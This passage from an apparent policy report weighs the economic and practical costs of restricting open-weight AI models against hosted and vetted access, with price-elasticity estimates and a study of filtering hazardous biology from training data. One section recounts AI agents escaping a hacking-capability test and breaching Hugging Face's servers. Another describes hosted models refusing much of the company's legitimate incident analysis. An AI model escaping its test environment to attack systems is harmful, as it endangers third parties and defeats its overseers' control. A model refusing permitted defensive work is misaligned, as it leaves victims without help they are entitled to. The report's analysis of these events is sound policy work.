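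Hosted AI use can also be monitored at an earlier stage than calls under escrow. Under escrow, the contents of a call stayed private until a court authorised a wiretap and two agents released their halves of the key. An AI provider normally receives requests in readable form, because its computers have to process them, so it can scan every conversation automatically without a warrant or a second organisation's agreement. The privacy of hosted access therefore depends on the company's policy and the law governing its records, while Clipper users had at least a mathematical guarantee that neither agent alone could decrypt their calls.

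This gives the provider much better information about misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its model to attack about thirty organisations. It closed the accounts, though a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. An escrow agent would have known nothing about the group until an investigator gave it a chip's serial number and requested the key.

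The records are also a target, like a store of keys. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. Providers can reduce this risk by deleting records quickly, but then they have less to search when they discover misuse that happened months earlier. *Keys Under Doormats* describes the same conflict between forward secrecy and recovery.

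Some providers also check their customers' identities. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for an official identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, though they can still do so with stolen documents or a borrowed account. The check also removes the anonymity that a Clipper phone allowed. The escrow agents identified each Clipper chip by its serial number and did not need a list of owners.

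Vetted-user programmes give approved customers more access than the public gets. OpenAI announced one in August 2025 that lets life scientists apply to use a less restricted version of GPT-5 for work such as biodefence. The closest precedent is the special treatment of banks under the DES export rules. Vetting works well if the people with a good reason to use a capability are few and easy to identify, as banks were. It works badly for a start-up or a student with no institution to vouch for them, and it gets slower and more expensive as the number of legitimate users grows.

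Hosted models have sold far better than Clipper phones despite closer monitoring, probably in part because customers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Other phones did the same job as Clipper phones without escrow, so buyers had no reason to accept the spare key. Until now, the best hosted models have usually been stronger than anything customers could download, and using them requires no expensive hardware. If open-weight models catch up, the people who most want to avoid monitoring will have an alternative, and e will fall for hosted access much as it did for escrow.

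Governments would find it difficult to build escrow into downloadable models. Clipper relied on a sealed chip because NIST could not find a reliable way to build escrow into software. Whoever runs a downloaded model can remove a reporting feature from the surrounding program or disconnect the computer from the internet. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company therefore can't choose an escrowed version of open weights as a compromise.

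## Which uses need the weights themselves

Most people who use a large model never work with its weights directly. They lose nothing if the developer withholds the weights but keeps selling hosted access. This substitution argument is the strongest objection to the argument from breadth of use. The objection is that v, the value each use loses, is close to zero, even if N in the inequality is enormous.

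### The case for substitutes

The idea behind the argument is structured access, a term from the researcher Toby Shevlane. The developer keeps the weights and offers the model's capabilities through an interface it controls, as summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) reviewed the main benefits claimed for open release and proposed less risky ways to get much of each benefit.

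One proposal was staged release, in which a developer offers larger and larger versions of a model through an API and watches how people use each. If a version needs many safety fixes, that is a reason not to publish the weights, because anyone who had them could remove the fixes. Another proposal was a research API that gives trusted researchers more freedom to fine-tune than ordinary customers get. A third was gated download, in which vetted recipients run the weights on their own hardware. The developer records who they are and what they plan to do, and marks each copy with a unique fingerprint.

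Seger and colleagues conceded that such methods "do not necessarily cover all losses". Staged release delays the benefits. A developer with more access requests than it can handle may favour its friends or commercial partners, and the permissions it grants determine which questions outside researchers can study. Under the MAIAM proposal, regulators would run the tiers of access, which deals with favouritism but doesn't help people whose work nobody foresaw. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing users by priority field may overlook them.

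Some companies that publish weights now defend structured access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. For models of intermediate risk, they recommend staged release, access for vetted researchers or controlled downloads. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

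Hosted access was needed as a substitute for the GLM-5.3 weights only temporarily. A lasting restriction would make the substitution permanent, and how well it would work depends on the use.

### Queries and confidential data

Hosted services already handle ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating a contract or finding a bug in a program. If weights were restricted, nearly all of this use would move to those services, though some users would pay more than they do now and filters would block some lawful requests.

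Whether confidential data requires the weights themselves is less clear. Many businesses accept hosted access if the provider promises "zero data retention", meaning it keeps no copy of what they send. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, saying it would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Customers objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* notes that rivals such as OpenAI had kept zero retention. By September Anthropic had backed down and announced a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until that was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

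Hosted services can meet the needs of many customers with confidential data, including some hospitals. American health-privacy law lets a hospital share patient records with a supplier that signs a suitable contract, and Anthropic lists which configurations of its top models such contracts cover. But hosted services don't help customers whose data must stay on their premises. A provider can also change its terms within a few months, as the events of 2026 showed.

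### Offline use and customisation

A hosted model doesn't work on a ship without an internet connection, and a robot that must react in a few milliseconds can't wait for a distant data centre. One partial solution is for the provider to install the model in the customer's own data centre while keeping control of the weights. Google began selling its Gemini models this way in 2025, including on some machines with no internet connection. This arrangement suits a ministry or a bank far better than a rural clinic.

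A rule that starts at two trillion parameters does not apply to the small models that run on phones and laptops, which limits the loss. The rule mainly affects organisations that could afford to run a very large model on their own premises.

Some customisation is also possible without the weights. Providers let customers fine-tune certain hosted models by uploading examples, which is often enough to teach a model a house style or a company's product codes. Seger and colleagues noted that a provider may limit the content of the examples, the amount of training or the customer's access to the result. Providers have a safety reason for such limits, because Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards too. The customer usually can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

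Deeper changes to a model require access to its weights. An engineer who has them can delete the less important ones so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, merge two models, or change how the model splits up text in a language it handles badly. Providers could offer more of these changes, but they have little commercial reason to do so for a language with few paying customers.

### Research, replication and withdrawal

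Seger and colleagues separated safety research by the access it needs. Measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice only requires sending it questions. Work on changing a model's behaviour usually requires fine-tuning, which an API can provide in part. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, requires reading and altering the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought outsiders lost little by not having this access, because the methods didn't yet work on the largest models. That judgement is now out of date, because in March 2025 Anthropic published detailed accounts of how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. Outsiders can do comparable work only on models whose weights they have.

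One advantage of structured access is that a developer can give vetted testers access to the model, information about it and time to test it before anyone can download it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists all three.

A scientist can name the dated version of a model used in an experiment, but nobody can replicate the experiment after the provider retires that version. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many published papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers who applied. Anyone with the downloaded weights of a model can rerun an experiment years later, though Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat the training without the data and code.

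Businesses also worry about models being withdrawn, and the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave them reason to. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies including Google and OpenAI write that customers want assurance against being locked in to one provider. Many of the signatories sell services built on open models, so they have an interest in saying so. Keeping an account with a second provider protects a customer if the first withdraws a model, but not if a government restricts every provider in its jurisdiction, or if the customer has spent a year fine-tuning a model that only one company hosts.

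### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main public library of open-weight models. AI agents attacked its servers from 9 to 13 July 2026 and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The company needed to find out quickly what the agents had reached.

It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which an attacker might also submit when planning the next step. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model.

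The team then installed GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyze the full log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials (passwords and access tokens) that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody has published a comparison with a hosted model that would do the same job.

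Vetted access would have dealt with the refusals. Uren (2026) mentions in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had for months been giving leading security firms access to models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, when the analysis with open models had already begun (OpenAI, 2026). If Hugging Face had arranged access beforehand, it could probably have done the same work on a hosted model, since the task didn't require changing or inspecting the weights.

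The need to protect credentials is a better argument for self-hosting. Hugging Face stressed that no attacker data or credentials left its systems during the GLM-5.2 analysis, although its blocked requests had presumably already sent some of the attack data to outside companies. Under the rule then in force, Anthropic would normally have kept anything sent to Fable 5 for at least 30 days. A victim can revoke stolen credentials, but it may have to read the log first to find out which ones the intruder has.

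The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI realised this only on 20 July (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). With a vetted OpenAI account, Hugging Face might have uploaded its evidence to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible. That could have helped here, because OpenAI might have recognised its own test sooner. But a victim that suspects its provider, or whose provider is also under attack, needs a tool that works without that provider.

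Vetted access would have served Hugging Face nearly as well as having the weights, if the company had arranged it in advance and accepted some risk to its data. Hugging Face is also easy to vet. But a small firm that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night may have no account and no time to apply, so it would do better with a downloaded model, provided it has the hardware.

Attackers also benefit from models that don't refuse requests. Uren cites research showing that people can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and expects these models to be capable of a similar attack soon. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

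### Which uses are lost and which move

Which uses a restriction prevents depends on whether it bans all downloads or only public ones. Gated download allows many uses that hosted access can't, but only for people who pass the vetting.

| Use | Only hosted access remains | Vetted users can also download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Moves | Moves |
| Confidential data | Mostly moves; lost where data may not leave the premises | Continues for vetted organisations |
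| Offline or low-latency operation | Lost, except on machines the provider installs | Continues for vetted organisations |
| Deep customisation | Simple fine-tuning moves; the rest is lost | Continues, but users can't freely share the results |
| Research on model internals | Mostly lost | Continues for vetted researchers with enough hardware |
| Reproducible science | Lost when the provider retires the version | Continues if those repeating the work also pass vetting |
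| Protection against withdrawal | Lost, apart from switching providers | Continues while the user may keep the copy |

Most users of a model's weights can switch to hosted access, so multiplying the whole user base by the full value of what they do with the model overstates the loss from restricting the weights. This substitution argument is much weaker for research on model internals and for work on data that can't leave the premises, where hosted access is often no substitute. It also fails for people who would never have applied for access, such as a student who downloads a model out of curiosity and finds a flaw in it, and nobody can count these people in advance.

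A restriction on new releases would leave users who need weights with the models already published. If it had begun in July 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 would still have been available on Hugging Face. The immediate loss may be small, because it would only be the difference between the best public model and the one withheld under the rule. But with each new generation of hosted models, a hospital or laboratory limited to the old weights would fall further behind.

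## Estimating the economic value lost when weights are restricted

Forgone value, the N × v of the earlier inequality, is what all users together lose in a year when a restriction leaves them with their next-best alternative. The total value of open models is larger because it also includes the value users would keep after switching.

Most published figures measure either total value or savings that users could make but don't. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledged in February 2026 that few studies had looked at the economic impact of open-weight models, and inferred it from related fields. For example, a European Commission study attributed €65–95 billion of the European Union's annual output to open science. A government can't use an analogy like this to estimate how much of the benefit would remain if users moved to hosted models.

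### Replacement cost

One way to estimate the value of a free product is to calculate what it would cost to make again, since its price doesn't reflect its value. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, does this for open-source software. It combines two datasets, according to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*. One records open-source code inside companies' products, and the other records code that people interact with on companies' websites.

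*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) estimates that programmers could rewrite all the widely used open source packages once for $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, the estimated cost would be $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, adds that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source software did not exist.

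The larger figure is more than 2,000 times the smaller one only because the two are based on different assumptions about what companies would do without the software. Many companies would buy a commercial product or share the cost of a new one, so the true loss is probably between the two.

The gap could be even wider for model weights. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and 10,000 companies use it. Retraining it once would cost $100 million, and retraining it separately for every company would cost $1 trillion. Neither would happen after a restriction, because most companies would rent a hosted model instead. If the restriction cost the companies an extra $50,000 a year each, the forgone value would be $500 million a year.

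### What users lose when the price rises

Economists usually measure a loss like this by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and the price they do pay. Suppose a restriction raises the price of using AI from p0 to p1, and people cut their use from q0 to q1. If demand follows a straight line between those two points, users lose

q1(p1 − p0) + ½(q0 − q1)(p1 − p0)

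The first term is the extra money people pay for the use they continue. The second is the surplus they lose on the use they abandon. It includes a factor of one half because the abandoned uses range from barely worth the old price to almost worth the new one, so the average loss is half the price rise.

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Suppose a small company uses 100 million tokens a month of an open-weight model at $1 per million. After a ban, it has to switch to a hosted model at $6 per million and cuts its use to 40 million tokens. It pays $5 more per million for those 40 million, or $200, and loses ½ × 60 × $5, or $150, in value on the 60 million it gives up. The total loss is $350 a month, although the company's bill rises by only $140.

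The country may lose less than the company does, because the $200 goes to the seller of the hosted model. If the seller is domestic, any part of the $200 that is profit is a transfer within the country. If serving a million tokens costs that seller $1, all of the $200 is profit and the country loses only $150. If it costs $6, none of it is profit and the country loses the full $350.

A simpler method multiplies the price gap by the original use. Here that gives $500, which is too high because it assumes the company would buy as many tokens at six times the price. The size of the error depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

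Two studies have estimated the price elasticity of demand using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and publishes what people use. In *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates an elasticity just above 1. The table applies both estimates to the same price rise from $1 to $6. These two rows assume a constant elasticity, so demand follows a curve instead of a straight line.

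| Demand | Tokens still used (millions) | Extra payment on those | Surplus lost on the rest | Total loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.06 | 90 | $449 | $18 | $467 |
| Straight line, as above | 40 | $200 | $150 | $350 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 17 | $83 | $96 | $179 |

Users lose more when their demand is less elastic, because they keep paying. But more of that loss is a transfer to sellers, so the country as a whole may lose less.

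Neither elasticity was meant to predict the effect of a ban. The lower one compares different models, and expensive models are often better, which hides much of the effect of price. The higher one comes from daily price changes among companies that host the same model. Their customers can switch hosts without changing anything else, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic than the higher estimate in the short run. Over several years, though, companies can redesign their products to use fewer tokens. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reports that some companies with very large bills for closed models have already begun to ration the use of those models.

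### Taking the open models away

The most widely quoted estimate for open models comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It uses OpenRouter's prices and token counts from May to September 2025, which covered just under 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. The usage-weighted average price was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, 87% less. The open models scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on a test of PhD-level science questions.

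Nagle and Yue then took each closed model in each week of the summer and looked for an open model that was cheaper and also scored higher on a benchmark (a standard test). For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. They calculated that if all use of the closed models had moved to such open models wherever one existed, total spending would have fallen by 57–80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several candidates. The median reduction was 70.6%. They extrapolated from a survey of company spending by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, to estimate a market of $35.1 billion in 2025. A saving of 70.6% on that is $24.8 billion a year. Two other estimates of the market's size gave savings of up to $48.3 billion.

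The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* is one of the policy papers that cite the $24.8 billion estimate. The figure measures money that users could have saved by switching to open models but didn't. A ban on open weights would not take this money from them, though it would remove the chance to save it later. Some users may also have been right not to switch. MIT Sloan reports that the estimate leaves out the cost of moving to a new model, which Nagle considers a valid reason to keep the current one.

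Nagle and Yue also did the calculation in reverse, which comes much closer to measuring forgone value. They removed the open models and moved their users to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. The extra cost came to 1.0–3.5% of all spending on the platform, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. Their better-known figure is 20 to 70 times as large.

Using the average price gap between open and closed models would have greatly overstated the extra cost of restricting weights. Open models had about a fifth of the tokens, and the gap was $1.63 per million tokens. Multiplying the two and scaling up to the whole market gives more than $7 billion a year. The true extra cost is far lower because companies such as Google also sell small, cheap closed models, and someone who was paying $0.23 per million tokens for an open model would switch to one of those.

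The reverse estimate still excludes fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines, so it misses most of the uses that hosted access serves badly. It also assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors. On the other hand, it assumes that users would buy just as many tokens at the higher price, which makes it somewhat too high.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. One that Nagle and Yue mention, by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, put the consumer surplus from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT at $97 billion. Only a small part of this total would be lost if a government restricted weights, because most of those chatbots run on hosted closed models, which would remain available.

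### How many people use open models

The reverse estimate depends on how much people use open models, which has changed quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as a closed coding model from xAI became popular. Nagle and Yue put the open share on OpenRouter between 15% and 30% from May to September. The two studies' summer estimates conflict, possibly because they treated free requests differently.

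Open models' share of OpenRouter traffic appears much higher in 2026. According to ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models*, Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in February, and American models processed 2.94 trillion. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts the share of open models from all countries at 69.1% of tokens in a recent snapshot, and adds that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy".

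The value lost rises with open models' share of use. If their share of tokens tripled from 20% to 60%, with prices and the extra cost per token at 2025 levels, losing them would add roughly 5–18% to total spending instead of 1–3.5%. This is only a scaling exercise, and OpenRouter's share is a poor guide to the share in the whole market.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Programming accounts for nearly half of their tokens. Larger companies tend to buy access to models from a cloud provider. Microsoft's service, Azure AI Foundry, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year. Demirer and colleagues found that the only widely used models on Azure AI Foundry were OpenAI's closed models.

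OpenRouter also misses every model that a company runs on its own machines, which shifts the error in the opposite direction. Downloads from Hugging Face give some idea of this use. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41.4% of downloads of generative models, five percentage points more than American models. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) told a congressional commission that by March 2026 the site also held over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file every time it starts and a single download can serve a million customers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* similarly cautions that public availability doesn't necessarily mean use.

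### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the committees found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. They warned that router data could "drastically understate" the total because of self-hosting.

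All three companies the committees questioned said they chose models for performance, cost, latency (the delay before an answer) and flexibility, and found the Chinese models competitive on each.

- **Airbnb** built a customer service agent on Qwen, which its chief executive called "fast and cheap", as Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported. It told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".
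- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, described the precautions it takes with open models. It treats their outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks that nobody has altered the model files. These precautions cost money, which a comparison of token prices leaves out.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, trained its own model, Composer 2, on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It advertised results comparable to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

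Cursor shows the difference between total and forgone value. Its maker, Anysphere, gained a great deal from Kimi because it didn't have to train a large model from scratch. But SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought the company in August 2026. By November Cursor was planning to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If Grok can do the same job, Cursor would now lose little from a ban on Kimi beyond the work of switching. A start-up without a parent company that trains models would lose much more.

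The committees chose companies that already used Chinese models, so the three cases show why some firms adopt them but can't be used to estimate how many do. They also did not put a dollar value on what the companies would lose.

Token counts also include use by criminals. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A price-gap calculation would count the attacker's savings on tokens as a benefit of open weights. None of the estimates here removes such use or subtracts the damage it does. Criminals' savings should be excluded from N × v, and the damage should be counted on the other side of the inequality.

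### What a cheap token buys

According to the committees, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, without adjusting for quality. Demirer and colleagues adjusted for quality using a combined score from eight benchmarks. Among 152 models, open ones cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score, so the closed ones cost nearly eight times as much. In a 2026 version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the difference at about 90%, which means closed models cost about ten times as much.

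Benchmarks may miss qualities that customers care about, such as reliability. Most customers in 2025 paid for closed models, which is hard to explain if a free-to-download model really did the same job for a tenth of the price. Inertia and misunderstanding explain some of this. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that queries to a Chinese model would reach China even if the model ran on their own computers. But some customers presumably knew of differences in quality that the benchmarks didn't measure, and for them the price gap, adjusted for quality, was smaller.

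The cost of a completed task is a better measure than the price of a token, since a weaker model may need more tokens to get the same result. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on decisions about cancer treatment. Running the test cost $2.07 with GLM-5, an open model, and $38.60, almost 19 times as much, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did no better than cheaper models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI help with programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

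Open models also differ widely in cost. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on investigating simulated computer intrusions. At the benchmark's usual limit, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored so closely that the difference could easily be chance. Without a limit, a run with Kimi K3 cost 19 times as much as one with GLM-5.3-flash, another open model among the leaders. In the cancer test, an open DeepSeek model cost about five times as much as GLM-5 and did no better. These differences are as large as many of those between open and closed models, so a single price ratio for open models hides much of this variation.

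Subsidies complicate the comparison further. The committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Chinese taxpayers and investors therefore pay for some of the savings that American customers make. From an American point of view, all these savings count towards forgone value, but for the world as a whole the subsidised part is mostly a transfer. The subsidised savings may also end, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

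Subsidies can't explain the whole gap, though, because many customers don't buy from the Chinese developer. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Those hosts pay for their own chips and electricity and compete for the same customers, which keeps their prices close to the cost of running the model. But they pay nothing towards training it. Closed developers have to recover training costs from their customers, so part of the gap goes towards making the next model.

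The value of self-hosting is harder to estimate. Companies have to pay for hardware when they run open weights on their own infrastructure, which Uren describes as free. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a machine with eight data-centre chips, enough for a medium-sized open model, costs about $15,000 a month. At the average open price of $0.23 per million tokens, the same money buys 65 billion tokens from a hosting company. The machine would have to process about 25,000 tokens per second around the clock to break even, which is probably more than it can manage. Against the average closed price of $1.86, it breaks even at about 8 billion tokens a month. A company that needs fewer tokens than that would self-host only if it valued control or confidentiality enough to pay extra, and neither router data nor token prices measure that value.

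### Competitors' prices and later inventions

Open models may save money for people who never use them, because a closed developer that raises its prices too far could lose customers to an open model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that this threat keeps prices down even if nobody switches. It points out that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

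This effect could easily be larger than the direct one. Nagle and Yue estimate that closed models took about 96% of a $35.1 billion market. If losing their open competitors let closed developers charge 10% more, customers would pay about $3.4 billion more a year, nearly three times the upper end of the reverse estimate. Most of that would be a transfer to the developers rather than a loss to the economy.

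The 10% figure is invented, and the evidence on actual prices is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of most closed models never changes after launch, whatever competitors do. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though DeepSeek had released much cheaper models in the meantime. But customers got a better model for about the same money, and the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Open models probably contributed to this fall, along with better chips and competition among closed developers, but no study has separated how much each contributed.

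A restriction on weights would also prevent some later inventions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models two ways openness helps other developers. Openness lowers the cost of adapting the current model to a particular job, and some of what the developer reveals improves later models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives the example of a harness, the software around a model that fits it to a task such as coding. A closed developer will build only a few harnesses for its own model, while anyone can build one for an open model and sell it. Much of this work could continue under a restriction because outsiders can also build harnesses on an API, but they would depend on the model's owner for access and price.

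Nagle and Yue think these spillovers may be worth more than the direct savings, and note that nobody has measured them. Any estimate would require guessing about inventions that never happened. Estimates of lost encryption sales in the 1990s varied nearly threefold, even though lost sales are much easier to estimate.

It is also unclear how long developers would keep releasing weights if there were no restriction. Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a company, so companies must be counting on later gains. If those gains don't arrive, some companies will stop releasing weights anyway, and a ban would take away less value than today's figures suggest.

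### All open weights, the largest models or one country's

The value lost depends on the best alternative that remains, so it differs greatly between a ban on all open weights and a narrower one. The table uses the earlier example of a company that used 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, with the same straight-line demand. The prices of the alternatives are invented.

| Restriction | Best alternative left | Price per million tokens | Monthly loss |
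|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest open models | A smaller open model that does nearly the same job | $1.50 | $48.50 |
| One country's open models | An open model from elsewhere that needs more tokens and more checking | $3.00 in effect | $176 |
| All open weights | A hosted closed model | $6.00 | $350 |

Most users would have a close substitute if a government restricted only the largest models. In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on the combined benchmark used by Demirer and colleagues, while the best model scored above 0.7. The average score for translation was only 0.32. The intrusion test supports this for 2026, because Kimi K3 is above the two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft and GLM-5.3-flash is below it. Programmers would lose more, since they use models closer to the frontier. Small models might also improve more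 slowly, because developers often train them to imitate the outputs of large ones.

Restricting one country's models costs more if that country makes most of the good ones. When Nagle and Yue looked for open models that were better and cheaper than popular closed ones, all the important ones they found came from China except OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. The House committees also found that the United States lacks an open-weight model with competitive price and performance. An American ban on Chinese weights would therefore push many users towards closed models today. It would cost them less if an American developer released a good alternative, and the committees want the government to support such an alternative.

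Who gains from the higher prices also depends on which government acts. If the United States banned Chinese weights, American customers would pay more, but American developers would collect much of the extra money, so the national loss would be smaller than the users' loss. If China stopped exporting its largest models, customers worldwide would pay more, and American developers would again collect part of the increase. If a European government banned Chinese weights, its companies' money would mostly go abroad, unless they switched to a European developer such as Mistral AI.

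The reverse estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion applies only if all open weights are lost, which would require action by both the United States and China. Even then it is too low, because it leaves out self-hosting, later inventions and the effect on closed models' prices. Users' total losses for 2025 could plausibly be several billion dollars, mostly from higher payments to closed developers. The 2026 figure is probably larger because people use open models more, but the available data aren't enough for a precise estimate.

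## Restricting dangerous capabilities and leaving the rest

If a developer could remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep the others, it could publish the weights with much less risk. Most users would still have a model to download, and N in the inequality would fall to the number of people who wanted the missing ability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

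Developers have four main ways to attempt it. They can:

- leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it;
- train a finished model to give up an ability before they publish it;
- publish smaller models and keep the largest one behind an API;
- publish the weights later, after they have tested the model and warned the people it could harm.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. How long that takes depends heavily on whether the model was trained to suppress dangerous knowledge or never learned it.

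### Training a model without the hazardous text

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. They trained one model on all of the text. For the others, they took out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon and put other text in its place.

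The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for key terms taken from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. Then a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, checked whether the remaining documents dealt with the hazardous topics, so a news story that mentioned a pathogen twice could stay in. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and dropped 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

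The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Its questions are harmless, but people with dangerous expertise would be able to answer them. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by chance. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

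The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that were trained on all the text and then had the knowledge suppressed. The team saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models' main advantage was durability. Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge in a finished model failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression in the other models but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered ones. So a business that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

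### What the filter leaves in place

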